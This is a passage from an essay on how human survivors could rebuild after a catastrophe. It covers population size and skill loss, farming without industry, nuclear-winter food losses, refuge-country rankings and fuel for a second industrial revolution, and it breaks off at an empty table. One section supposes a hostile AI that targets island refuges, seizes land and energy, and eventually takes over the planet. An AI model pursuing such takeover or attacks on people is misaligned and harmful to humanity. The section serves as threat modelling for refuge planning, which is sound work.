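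This last reply is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to refute. Its defenders can answer any example of a small population with complicated tools by saying that the population must have had outside contacts. Henrich did something like this with the Andaman Islanders, whose tools were more complicated than expected for their climate. He suggested that they had learned from mainland Asia, based on a few mentions in Chinese, Japanese and Arab writings. Read was not persuaded by the later evidence either, and concluded in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support the model.

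Results also depend on how a model defines complexity. In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead used a definition from the economist Herbert Simon, based on how much the parts of a thing depend on one another, and found that population size mattered much less.

Researchers also disagree about what people do as their skills decline. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a village that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some of its people to disease, and then catches only 90. The villagers might carry on as they are, since they have fewer people to feed, or they might practise more. Henrich and colleagues reply that some tools stop working if people forget how to make one part. An archer who cannot make a bowstring has no use for a well-made bow. Survivors would probably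 meet both situations, since a badly kept field still produces some grain but a generator with a badly wound coil may produce no electricity.

### Experiments with small groups

Experimenters can control who learns from whom, unlike researchers studying historical populations such as eighteenth-century Pacific islanders. In a computer game that Derex and colleagues ran in 2013, players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more difficult fishing net that earned more. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to lose the ability to make the net and rely on the arrowhead. In another experiment, people learning knots and image editing maintained a higher level of skill when they had more predecessors to learn from. In both experiments, learners could see who had scored best and ignore everyone else.

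The advantage disappeared when learners could not ignore the poor examples. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 students make paper planes. Some worked in chains of eight generations, in which each student studied the planes of one, two or four predecessors before making their own. Others each made eight planes without seeing anyone else's.

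| What students saw | Change in flight distance from first plane to eighth |
|---|---|
| One predecessor's plane | 1.2 metres further |
| Two predecessors' planes | 0.2 metres further |
| Four predecessors' planes | 0.2 metres less |
| Only their own earlier planes | 1.4 metres further |

Fay and colleagues suggest that people could not remember several planes at once. This does not refute Henrich, because seeing four planes on a table is not much like living among thousands of people who all know who the best boatbuilder is. The experiment is better evidence on how to train apprentices, who might do best with one good master and plenty of practice. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) also found that people who kept working alone did far better than groups given the same total time.

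These experiments are short, and most real crafts take years to learn. *Linking Observed Learning Patterns to the Evolution of Cultural Complexity* (Bell, 2015) came closer to real conditions by studying women in Tonga as they learned an unfamiliar weaving technique. According to Henrich and colleagues, the women's results followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β suggest that the skill could decline if the teachers were not good enough.

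Mathematical models also suggest that joining groups together could help a great deal. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), the number of tools a population eventually has rises with the square of its size, or with the fourth power for tools that combine earlier inventions. Two groups that merged would therefore eventually have two to eight times as many tools as their combined total if they stayed apart. The exact powers depend on the model's assumptions about invention and loss, so they are not a forecast for Europe's urban survivors, but the general result is another reason for scattered towns to keep in touch.

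### Specialists and industry

Henrich's model treats every suitable adult as a possible boatbuilder, but in larger societies people specialise. Someone who works iron every day can master techniques that a farmer who mends a hoe twice a year never will. Vaesen and colleagues think specialisation could explain why larger societies have more complicated tools, since neither of the two supporting studies accounted for it.

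Specialising also reduces the number of people learning each skill. The valley's 1,000 learners could maintain a skill with an α/β of up to about 7.5, whereas 50 apprentice smiths could manage only about 4.5. Leaving ironwork to the smiths would help preserve its most difficult techniques only if full-time practice reduced α by at least 3β. That seems plausible for ironwork, but less so for bridge-building if the valley needs a bridge only every 30 years.

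A village smith can do a lot with scrap, charcoal and a few tools, many of them homemade. Industrial trades depend far more on one another. To make electric motors from raw materials, people have to mine and smelt copper, draw it into wire, insulate the wire, and make steel, bearings and machine tools. But a wire works might produce more wire in a week than a valley could use in a year, so its workers would have little to do the rest of the time. As Adam Smith pointed out in the eighteenth century, the size of the market limits how far people can divide their work.

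Nobody seems to have measured how many people an industrial society needs. A rough estimate is the number of trades times the number of people needed in each, divided by the share of the population free to work in them. Rodriguez estimates that with preindustrial methods, one person in six has to farm. Others have to look after children, build houses and make clothes. The table assumes that this leaves one person in ten for industrial trades.

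| Industrial trades | People in each | Specialists | Population needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 10 million |

The highest figure is 250 times the lowest, and all the inputs are guesses. Even deciding what counts as a separate trade is hard. A computer chip factory, for example, buys machines and chemicals from companies in several countries, and those companies have their own suppliers.

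On the same assumption, the shelter would have 15 industrial specialists. The valley would have 500, enough for ten trades of 50 people each. The urban survivors, if united, would have 7,500, enough for the smallest industrial society in the table but far too few for the next. Salotti's figure of 110 settlers for Mars does not contradict this, because a group with enough working hours might still have nobody who knew how to do a particular job.

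Salvage would reduce the number of trades needed at first. People with a warehouse full of copper wire do not need a wire works, and a machinist can use an old lathe for decades. They could use that time to increase their numbers or find other survivors, but somebody would have to practise drawing wire before the warehouse was empty.

### Books and teachers

In Henrich's model, each generation copies the last, so mistakes build up. With a good manual, every generation can start again from the original standard, because the text stays the same even if the previous generation learned it badly.

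Books teach a hard skill less effectively than a teacher at first, but they can stop its decline over generations. Suppose the archery grandmaster, who scores 150, writes a manual. Pupils who learn from it usually score 140 points below him, compared with 120 for those he teaches in person. The best of ten readers would then average about 68, compared with 88 for the best pupil he teaches himself. In the next generation, the best reader would still average about 68, but the best of that pupil's own pupils would reach only 25. The figure of 140 is invented, but the same thing happens whenever a small group learns a hard skill.

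How much less effective they are depends on the skill. Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017), in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, asked people to tie knots. Some participants saw only the finished knot, others also saw the stages of tying it, and others worked with a partner who already knew how. Having a partner helped with the most complex knots but made no difference with the simpler ones. A teacher, unlike a picture, can watch what a learner does and correct the particular mistake.

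Knots are a fairly easy test for written instructions, because the learner can see whether the knot is right and try again immediately. A smith who hardens a chisel has to judge the steel's temperature by its colour, which looks different in sunlight and in a dark workshop. If the smith misjudges the colour, the chisel may look perfect and break a week later. This kind of tacit skill is hard to learn from a text, because the words "dull red" mean little to someone who has never seen the right colour.

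Long procedures are difficult too. The people of Tierra del Fuego made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, with seven different tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. A manual could list all of these, but Henrich notes that straightening gnarled wood and attaching the feathers involve fine details that are hard to work out, and that small errors badly affect how the arrow flies.

Most technical manuals are also written for readers who can order parts and materials. Lewis Dartnell wrote *The Knowledge* for people rebuilding after a collapse, who cannot. Survivors could learn from a guide like that which materials to heat together and why, for instance, which could save them years of trying the wrong things. They would still need many failed attempts to learn how to do it well, and enough spare food to live on while they practiced.

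People can learn things from old objects that nobody wrote down. Henrich and colleagues describe how Tongans lost a weaving technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition, and how people have begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. Urban survivors would have millions of objects to take apart. Someone who took apart a worn-out pump could learn how its valves fit together, but not how the maker cast them.

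Books would help most while some people with practical experience were still alive. A retired machinist could show apprentices which instructions matter and what a properly cut thread feels like, and the apprentices could add notes and drawings for the next generation. If the survivors put off this training for 40 years because salvaged machines still worked, they would have only the manuals to learn from.

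Some skills also need a steady supply of cases. About 3% or 4% of babies are in the breech position at birth, with their feet or bottom first, and delivering them safely takes experience. The valley's midwives, with 200 births a year, would see about seven breech births a year, while the shelter's midwife, with six births a year, would see one about every five years. Working in the valley for a while would give her more practice, if she could get there.

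## Where survivors could feed themselves and find resources

The best place to farm after an AI catastrophe depends partly on whether the climate has changed. If industry stops but the climate stays normal, farmers who already use little fuel and fertiliser lose the least. If soot from burning cities dims the sun, latitude and closeness to the sea matter more than farming methods, and much of the Northern Hemisphere might grow almost nothing for several years.

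### Farming without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimated how far crop yields would fall if power grids failed worldwide and stayed down. It covered maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat. The study first measured how today's yields vary with fertiliser, manure, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil, and then removed these inputs in two steps.

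In the first year, farmers still have enough diesel above ground to run the world's farm machinery for about a year, and leftover fertiliser covers about 12% of normal use. But electric irrigation pumps stop immediately, and people slaughter most of their livestock for food, which leaves less manure. From the second year, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticides are gone, and farmers plough with cattle.

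| Crop or region | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| North America and Oceania | 30% | 48% |
| Europe and South America | 25% | 44% |
| Asia | About 32% | About 32% |
| Africa | About 26% | About 26% |

In parts of Central Europe, the loss reaches 75%. Moersdorf and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger, because they had no suitable data on seed, crop varieties or farmers' knowledge. An earlier estimate, based on preindustrial yields, was a 60% fall. The model also assumes one working animal for every five hectares, though few modern cattle have done such work. The small loss estimated for Africa is less certain than the other results, because the model fits poorly where yields are already low and many African areas lacked data.

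A large percentage loss can still leave a decent harvest. Suppose the yield of a wheat field in Central Europe drops by 75%, from eight tonnes a hectare to two, while that of a grain field in Africa drops by 26%, from two tonnes to about one and a half. The European hectare would still feed eight or nine people and the African one about six, before setting aside seed. But Europe's cities depend on the six tonnes that would be lost.

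How much low yields matter depends on how many people survive. At two tonnes a hectare, Europe's 75,000 urban survivors would need fewer than 9,000 hectares, a tiny part of the continent's cropland. They would run short of farmers and working animals long before they ran short of land. If a shutdown left most Europeans alive, hundreds of millions could starve at the same yields.

### Farming with less sunlight

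Firestorms in bombed cities could push soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and cause years of dimmer, colder weather. Researchers have combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would affect food supplies.

| Soot | Example of a war | Direct deaths | Fall in crop calories | People without food by the end of the second year |
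|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 warheads | 27 million | 7% | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 warheads | 164 million | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | The United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 360 million | About 90% | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, have eaten their stores by the end of the first year, and divert half of their livestock grain to people. It also assumes that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. The models leave out the loss of fuel and fertiliser, which would make things worse. They also leave out greenhouses and a switch to hardier crops, which would help.

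The average temperature over cropland falls by as much as 1.5 °C in the smallest case and almost 15 °C in the largest, and the cooling lasts about ten years. In the largest case, harvests are worst three or four years after the war. People who left a shelter when their food ran out after two years would be planting while conditions were still getting worse.

The amount of soot is in dispute. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers who study islands as refuges, mention an estimate of 30 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia, with a 90% range of 14 to 66 million. In the models, 27 million tonnes leaves 1.4 billion people without food and 37 million leaves 2.1 billion. Accepting this estimate would therefore cut the toll by more than half from the most severe case, which is best read as a worst case.

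Recorded history includes an example of milder cooling, but nothing close to a fall of 15 °C. The 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia cooled the world's land by about 1.9 °C the following year and contributed to famines in parts of Europe, India and China, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023).

Researchers also disagree about how well people could adapt. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) found that adequate diets are technically possible even in an extreme case, if people quickly start producing foods that need little sunlight. One such food, protein from microbes that feed on natural gas, requires a working chemical industry. Survivors who had lost their factories could more realistically grow seaweed if they lived near a suitable coast, or fungi on wood if they lived near a forest.

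All these death tolls assume that the world's population is nearly intact at the start. In the largest case, a little over a fifth of the world's food supply remains, which would feed a tenth of humanity if those people lived where the food grew. Very small populations could live on food that others had left behind. If the grain stores survived the war, 75,000 people scattered across Europe might get through ten cold years on stored food, depending on how much of it spoiled. The 5,000 farmers in the valley would be in more danger, despite their skill, because they might have only a year's grain and no warehouses nearby.

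### Why the best places differ

Boyd and Wilson report how much food various islands produce per person now and how much they would produce after a war that released 150 million tonnes of soot. A person needs about 2,200 kilocalories a day to avoid losing weight. The table combines their figures with Moersdorf and colleagues' later-year losses for each continent. For Vanuatu it uses the African loss, because most farmers there, like those in Africa, buy few inputs.

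| Kilocalories per person per day | Now | Without industry | With 150 million tonnes of soot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,900 | 6,700 | 9,500 | 4,900 |
| New Zealand | 9,600 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,100 |
| Iceland | 11,700 | 6,500 | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,300 | 2,400 | 3,100 | 2,300 |
| Philippines | 2,500 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 700 |

This comparison is rough because it applies losses in four grain crops to all food, including milk and meat from pasture, and because Boyd and Wilson took their numbers from a preprint and later revised some of them. Still, it suggests that a country's surplus matters more than its percentage loss. Without industry, Oceania would lose as large a share of its yields as any other region, yet Australia would grow three times what its people need. New Zealand and Iceland would have plenty in either case alone but would fall slightly short if both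 happened together, as they easily could after a nuclear war.

If sunlight were reduced, the Southern Hemisphere would fare better than the Northern because no country there has nuclear weapons, the soot would be somewhat thinner, and the surrounding ocean would hold its heat. The tropics would also have an advantage because they start warmer. A tropical field that cools by 8 °C may still grow potatoes, while a Canadian wheat field that cools by as much may not thaw in time for sowing.

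*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on where people would best withstand sunlight reduction, the loss of infrastructure, or a pandemic. According to the review, if reduced sunlight cooled the climate, frozen ground could damage water pipes in most places north of about 25 degrees north, including all of Europe. Fish catches would mostly fall, and wind and solar power would weaken.

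After a loss of infrastructure, by contrast, they favour places with plenty of wood and with smallholders who use few chemicals. Parts of southern Africa and South America may suit both cases. A high mountain valley in Central Asia might be an excellent place to avoid an epidemic or a power failure, but even a few degrees of cooling could make its growing season too short for crops.

### Rankings of refuge countries

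Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, scored 20 island states on their population, location, resources and society. All had more than 250,000 people and no land borders. Australia came first because it produces far more food and energy than it uses, and New Zealand and Iceland came next. According to the University of Otago, Boyd and Wilson preferred larger populations as more likely to restart a technological civilisation. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), an update that drew on the first months of Covid-19, kept these three countries in the same order, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58 out of 1.

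Data from the pandemic give this approach some support. Jehn and colleagues report that islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. But China and Western Australia also kept the virus out for long periods, so well-run border controls can sometimes protect places that aren't islands.

Boyd and Wilson first asked which of 38 islands could still feed themselves if sunlight were reduced. In the worst case, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could. Boyd and Wilson then ranked islands on 13 measures, including energy, manufacturing, political stability, education and health security. The top three were the same as before.

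King and Jones (2021), in *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of ‘Nodes of Persisting Complexity’*, considered a different danger, in which environmental damage and scarce resources bring down industrial civilisation, slowly or abruptly. They looked for countries that might keep some government, technology and specialised work, and put New Zealand first on a shortlist that also included Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland.

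The United Kingdom is the strangest entry on the shortlist. By King and Jones's own figures, it has about 0.3 hectares of farmland per person, less than France, Denmark or Finland, which were left out. New Zealand has 2.3 hectares and Australia almost 16. The United Kingdom also has nuclear weapons, which makes it one of the most likely targets in a nuclear war, and in the most severe soot case it would lose around 90% of its food. It might do well in a slow decline, but it would be one of the worst places to be after a nuclear war.

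Iceland's prospects are also unclear. Boyd and Wilson rank it third for surviving a reduction in sunlight, but Jehn and colleagues found the evidence conflicting because Iceland is so far north. In the most severe case, Iceland would lose 70% of its food production, while Vanuatu would lose only 4%.

The agreement about Australia and New Zealand is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rankings share many assumptions. King and Jones started with the 20 countries that score best on an index of vulnerability to climate change and readiness to adapt. Nearly all of these are rich, so King and Jones never assessed the farmland of most poor countries. Boyd and Wilson's average gives internet use and military spending the same weight as food. Jehn and colleagues counted how often the literature describes each country as resilient, and they admit that much of that literature comes from a small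 group of researchers who study Australia and New Zealand.

Which measures matter also depends on how survivors would live. Education and manufacturing matter for keeping hospitals and factories running, but for a community that lives by gardening and fishing, the Solomon Islands or Vanuatu might be better than Iceland. National averages also hide differences within countries. Jehn and colleagues suggest that Tasmania, which has a mild climate and plenty of farmland, might serve as a refuge within Australia.

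### New Zealand without imports

New Zealand comes first or second in three of these rankings, but it could struggle if ships stopped arriving. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not come through a nuclear war with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson disagree, for reasons mostly unrelated to how much food the country can grow.

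By one calculation, even after the largest war, the dairy products New Zealand now exports would provide 142% of the calories its people eat. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production* found that frost-resistant crops, at current production levels, could not feed everyone. Both results can be true if cows can keep grazing on hardy grass. But milk spoils within days, and somebody has to collect it, process it and take it to the cities.

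Most of that work needs diesel, and New Zealand imports all its refined fuel. Its only oil refinery has closed, and it makes very little biofuel. When Boyd and Wilson wrote, 1.2% of its vehicles were electric. Food travels almost entirely by road, and ships between the two main islands also burn diesel. Suppose the country had enough fuel for 30 days of normal use. If the government reserved it for farming and food deliveries, and these used a tenth of normal consumption, it would last 300 days, which might cover one harvest but would not cover two.

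Machine parts would run out less predictably. New Zealand imports valves, lubricating oil, tyre rubber and electronics, and companies often fly in foreign specialists to repair essential machinery. A hydroelectric dam needs no imported fuel, but a worn bearing could stop a turbine, and a failed transformer could cut off a town while the dam kept generating. Some major banks also store their data overseas. Jehn has noted that the country makes none of the ingredients for its most-used drugs.

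Fertiliser is less of a worry. According to Jehn and colleagues, New Zealand makes its own nitrogen fertiliser, and its soils may contain enough phosphorus for years or even decades. The fertiliser plant would still need spare parts.

Boyd and Wilson think these failures could make one another worse until the country was farming at about an eighteenth-century level. They describe how this could happen without estimating how likely it is, and they may underrate people's ability to improvise. About five million New Zealanders would still be alive, with good land, hydroelectric dams and plenty of machinery to strip for parts. If one farm worker fed six people, as Rodriguez assumes for good preindustrial methods, about 830,000 of them would have to farm. They would suffer a severe loss of technology but still be far better off than people almost anywhere else.

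Feeding people and keeping industry running require different preparations. Boyd and Wilson suggest that Australia and New Zealand concentrate on fuel, transport and manufacturing instead of emergency foods. Trade between the two countries would help, though Australia also relies on imported fuel and medicine.

### What a place needs besides food

A place that can feed a few thousand people may still offer them little chance of doing anything else. The quantities below are rough estimates of what the valley's 5,000 farmers, in 1,000 households, would need.

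If each household burned five cubic metres of firewood a year, and a hectare of managed woodland grew the same amount, the valley would need about ten square kilometres of woodland. Heating and cooking would use nearly all the wood. Smelting enough iron from ore for 200 one-kilogram hoe blades a year might take 15 tonnes of wood, less than 1% of the total. In a cold decade, people would burn more wood while the trees grew more slowly, so a valley with barely enough woodland in normal times could lose all of it.

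A stream that carries 100 litres a second and drops five metres can deliver about three kilowatts through a simple waterwheel, as much power as 40 people can sustain by turning handles. The wheel could grind grain, saw timber or work the bellows of a forge, as long as the stream did not freeze or dry up.

Survivors would seldom need ore at first. A typical car contains around 900 kilograms of steel, enough for over four years' supply of hoe blades, and the steel from a hundred abandoned cars would outlast several generations if people kept it dry. Most of this metal is near roads and towns, so the communities best protected by their remoteness would have the least scrap and would have to bring it in.

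Navigable water makes it much easier to transport resources. A horse that pulls about a tonne on a reasonable road can tow 30 tonnes or more in a river barge. A community on a river can bring in iron, salt and grain from 100 kilometres away, when it might otherwise be limited to what its animals can carry over the hills. The river could also bring infected travellers or raiders, so the community might want to live some distance upstream and control the landing.

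Neighbours provide marriage partners, teachers and food after a bad harvest. If two valleys each lose their crop one year in ten, and the failures are independent, both lose it in the same year only once a century on average. Reduced sunlight would remove much of this protection by ruining every harvest at once.

A wooded river valley a few days' travel from a ruined town would suit these needs better than the most isolated place on the map. Isolation is most valuable during the catastrophe. Afterwards, survivors need a way to reach other places, and people on an island with no boats or boatbuilders might be stranded.

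### If an AI chooses its targets

A virus or a cloud of soot affects islands differently from continents, but an AI could deliberately target islands because people might survive there. The published rankings would work equally well as a list of places to attack first.

Border closures would be much less effective. American Samoa kept influenza out in 1918 because the virus could arrive only by ship, but an AI with human helpers could release a disease in Reykjavik, Auckland and Perth on the same day. Turchin and Green also warn in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that birds can carry diseases to islands.

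Several qualities that raise a country's score could also attract an attack. Boyd and Wilson give credit for manufacturing, education and military spending, all of which would make a country a greater threat to an AI that feared rivals. They count Australia as a possible nuclear target because of its alliance with the United States and the intelligence base at Pine Gap. Vanuatu has no such base and almost no heavy industry, so an AI would gain little by destroying it.

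An AI that wanted land and energy might also start with the places that seem best for survivors. Australia has vast areas of sunny, thinly populated land and produces over three times the energy it uses. Iceland has hydroelectric and geothermal power and a climate that makes data centres cheap to cool. In a pandemic these resources would help the inhabitants, but an AI might take them for its own industry. If it went on to take the whole planet, even people in Vanuatu would only have more time before it reached them.

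A worldwide cyberattack on power grids is the closest to a deliberate AI attack of the hazards Jehn and colleagues review. Countries with older grids may do better because engineers can run them by hand, as Ukrainians did after Russian attacks on their digital controls. That favours some poorer countries over the highly connected ones near the top of the rankings.

The rankings would be most reliable if an AI started a nuclear war or shut down the power and then stopped working, without trying to eliminate the survivors, so how far to trust them depends on how likely that is. Suppose Australia has a 60% chance of surviving an untargeted catastrophe but only a 10% chance if an AI targets it, while Vanuatu has a 40% chance either way because no one would attack it. Australia is then the better refuge only if the chance of a targeted attack is below 40%. These percentages are invented, and nobody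 has reliable ones, which is a reason to prepare several kinds of refuge instead of relying only on the top-ranked country.

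## How far each group could rebuild

The 5,000 farmers in the valley could probably keep farming, work scrap iron and build watermills for as long as they survived, but there would be too few of them to make electric motors or antibiotics. The 150 people in the shelter might starve before they could build a motor, even if they knew how one works. Europe's 75,000 urban survivors could rebuild the most, but they would have to gather in towns to do it, because they could rebuild almost nothing if they stayed apart.

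### The levels in order

The table shows what people would need at each level if they had to make things instead of salvaging them. The population figures are rough guesses, based on how many trades each level involves and how many people it takes to keep a trade going.

| Level | Main inputs | Skills | Population | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure farming | Seed, soil, animals, hand tools | Growing and storing crops | A few hundred | Saving seed through two bad harvests |
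| Metalworking | Scrap or ore, charcoal, clay | Smelting, forging, hardening | 1,000 with scrap, several thousand with ore | Getting iron from ore |
| Water and wind power | A stream or steady wind, timber, iron fittings | Carpentry, gearing | A few thousand | Training the next millwright |
| Steam and electricity | Fuel, copper, machine tools | Machining, winding coils | 40,000 to 500,000 | Making accurate parts |
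| Chemicals and medicine | Acids, alkalis, glass, clean water | Chemistry, sterile work | About 500,000 | Purifying antibiotics |
| Computer chips | Very pure silicon, gases, precise optics | Thousands of narrow specialities | Tens of millions or more | Replacing any missing supplier |

Farming is secure when a community can lose a harvest and still sow the next one. Suppose a village eats 100 tonnes of grain a year and sows 25, and each grain yields five, as was common before modern farming. The harvest of 125 tonnes just covers both. If the yield halves to 62.5 tonnes, setting aside the seed leaves enough food for four and a half months. After a second harvest like that, people would probably eat the seed too. Survivors should do better because modern crops yield far more. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future*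 that such crops would make farming much easier to restart than it was to invent.

Working scrap metal takes little equipment. Rodriguez, in her draft on rebuilding, describes a machinist who built a whole metal workshop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Other people have since done the same, though he didn't have to grow his own food while he worked. The long, accurate screw that guides a lathe's cutting tool is one of the hardest parts to make from scratch, and craftsmen took 200 to 300 years to perfect it. Survivors could take one from an abandoned factory and use it to cut more. Smelting ore is the weak point, because people with plenty of scrap have no reason to practise it.

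Watermills suit small communities. The Domesday survey of 1086 recorded about 6,000 mills in England, roughly one for every 300 people. At that rate the valley would have 17. If each lasted 40 years, the valley would need a new one every two or three years, often enough to train apprentices. The shelter's one mill would need replacing after 40 years, by which time its builder might be dead.

Using electricity is much easier than making electrical equipment. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators, and survivors with a river and some abandoned cars could do the same. Making a new generator would require the same trades as making an electric motor. Steam engines depend on accurate machining. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but he couldn't get a good enough cylinder for a large one until John Wilkinson built a new boring machine in the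 mid-1770s.

Villagers could do some useful chemistry. They could make soap from fat and wood ash, and lime by roasting seashells. Heating wood in a sealed metal box would give them charcoal and, with some care, acetic acid, methanol, turpentine and pitch. Sulphuric acid would be harder to make because miners have taken most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur, so survivors would have to roast pyrite.

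Antibiotics are even harder to make, although the mould that produces penicillin grows on spoiled food. In 1941 an Oxford team gave the drug to a policeman with a severe infection, and he began to recover. Even with a university laboratory in a functioning country, the team had so little penicillin that they extracted some from his urine to reuse. The supply still ran out, and he died.

Computer chips matter least to survivors. By 1955 rich countries had antibiotics, power grids and jet aircraft, and nobody had yet made a chip.

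Salvaged equipment would let a small group live with more advanced technology than it could maintain. A town with 200 solar panels would have electric light for decades, perhaps even after it had lost everyone who could repair the inverters that convert the panels' current. When the last inverter failed, the town would have to rely on what its people could make.

### Is there enough fuel for a second industrial revolution?

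The first industrial revolution ran largely on coal. Steam engines pumped water out of mines so that miners could dig more coal, and ironworks used the coal to smelt iron for more engines. Engineers made each generation of engines more efficient. Lewis Dartnell calls this a positive feedback loop in a passage that MacAskill quotes, and both worry that survivors might be unable to restart it.

Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that people have already extracted the easily accessible oil, so a new civilisation would have to develop along a different path. He also wrote an essay for the magazine Aeon about restarting civilisation without fossil fuels, which Lall (2015) summarises in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels*. Lall offers Brazil as the answer because companies there make iron with charcoal.

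#### The coal that is left

MacAskill says that miners have exhausted most of the coal near the surface, but that a few large deposits remain. He thinks there might be enough coal left to industrialise once more, but not twice. He therefore wants to leave that coal in the ground, and gives this as one reason to stop burning fossil fuels. In *William MacAskill*, a review of his book, Clover (2022) supports cutting emissions but expects many readers to find this reason absurd or too abstract.

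Toby Ord is more optimistic, arguing in *The Precipice* that abandoned mines would make coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century. The world's largest mine, an open pit in Wyoming, has produced about 66 million tons in a year, several times what Britain mined in 1800. Survivors living beside it could fill carts from the exposed seam.

Few survivors would live near easily accessible coal, though. Britain's remaining coal is mostly deep underground in flooded workings. Open pits can also fill with water once the pumps stop, and exposed coal sometimes catches fire. Ord's argument works for parts of the United States and Australia but doesn't help much in Britain.

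Ritchie and Dowlatabadi report in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* that estimates of world coal reserves fell by two-thirds in two decades, while costs rose much faster than expected. This matters more for climate forecasts than for survivors. Reserves are what companies can mine profitably with modern machines, and a third of the old estimate would still be far more than a million people could burn. Survivors would need coal they could dig with picks and simple pumps, and reserve estimates don't measure how much of that there is.

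#### Charcoal in Brazil

Brazil makes iron with charcoal on an industrial scale, in commercial furnaces supplied by eucalyptus plantations. *Book Review* overstates this in suggesting that the country's steel industry runs on charcoal, since most Brazilian steel comes from plants that use imported coal. Charcoal furnaces also have to be smaller than the largest coal-based ones, because charcoal crumbles under a heavy load.

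Brazil is a less convincing test of starting again without fossil fuels. The plantations use diesel lorries, chainsaws and bought fertiliser, and eucalyptus in Brazil grows several times faster than most trees in northern Europe. The furnaces also supply a country that already has machine tools and a power grid.

Even so, survivors could probably grow enough wood for iron. If a million people wanted 20 kilograms of iron each per year, and each tonne of iron took ten tonnes of dry wood, several times what a modern charcoal furnace needs, they would use 200,000 tonnes of wood a year. If a hectare of managed woodland grew two and a half tonnes a year, they would need 800 square kilometres of it, a square about 28 kilometres on each side.

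Energy for everything else is a bigger problem. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year, counting all fuels. A tonne of dry wood holds about 5,000, so matching that use would take eight tonnes of wood per person each year, the yield of 3.2 hectares.

| People in Europe | Woodland needed | Share of Europe's land |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 2,400 square kilometres | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 32,000 square kilometres | 0.3% |
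| 75 million | 2.4 million square kilometres | 24% |
| 750 million | 24 million square kilometres | 240% |

Wood could never meet the energy needs of Europe's present population, but the 75,000 urban survivors would need a forest slightly smaller than Luxembourg. They would run short of woodcutters before forest. If one worker could fell, cut and haul half a tonne a day by hand, they would need 4,800 full-time woodcutters, nearly two-thirds of the 7,500 people they could spare for industrial trades. They would therefore have to live on much less energy than Europeans use now.

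#### Better engines and running water

MacAskill accepts that charcoal could replace coal in a furnace, but doubts whether survivors could redevelop steam turbines and combustion engines efficient enough to run on it. Efficiency determines how much woodland an engine needs. A ten-kilowatt engine that runs for 2,500 hours a year does 25,000 kilowatt-hours of work. At 1% efficiency, about that of the first steam engines, it would burn 500 tonnes of wood a year, the annual growth of 200 hectares. At 10% efficiency, it would need only 20 hectares.

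The first engine builders started with engines that wasted fuel because they didn't know of a better design, and the waste was tolerable because many of the engines stood at coal mines. Survivors with a textbook could start with a later design if they could machine the parts. Waterwheels could drive their lathes in the meantime. The fuel problem MacAskill raises is therefore largely a problem of machining, which depends more on people and practice than on geology.

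Running water can also make electricity without fuel. In the early twentieth century Norway used hydropower to make nitrogen fertiliser, although it could import steel and machinery. Wind provides less power. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted a generator, which is only slightly more than the average European's total energy use. That much electricity could do a lot for a village but not for a city.

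Scarce coal would therefore probably slow industrialisation and change where it happened, without preventing it. A reader of Rodriguez's draft raised the strongest objection, which is that expensive energy might keep output from ever growing faster than population. People would then have more children but never get richer, and might never industrialise.

That danger would be greatest once the land was full and people needed it for food. A small population with plenty of forest would have more fuel per person but too few specialists. Between those extremes, Europe could have a long period with enough people to run an industry and enough trees to fuel it. At 1% growth, a population of 500,000 would take about 500 years to reach 75 million.

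### Evidence from history

Farming began independently in several places, all after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez concludes that survivors who lost farming would regain it within years if the climate was suitable. Jehn (2024) thinks people would be unlikely to establish it again, because modern humans lived for about 200,000 years before anyone first did. He allows that a suitable climate might raise the chance.

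| Stage | Jehn's estimate | Evidence | How often it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
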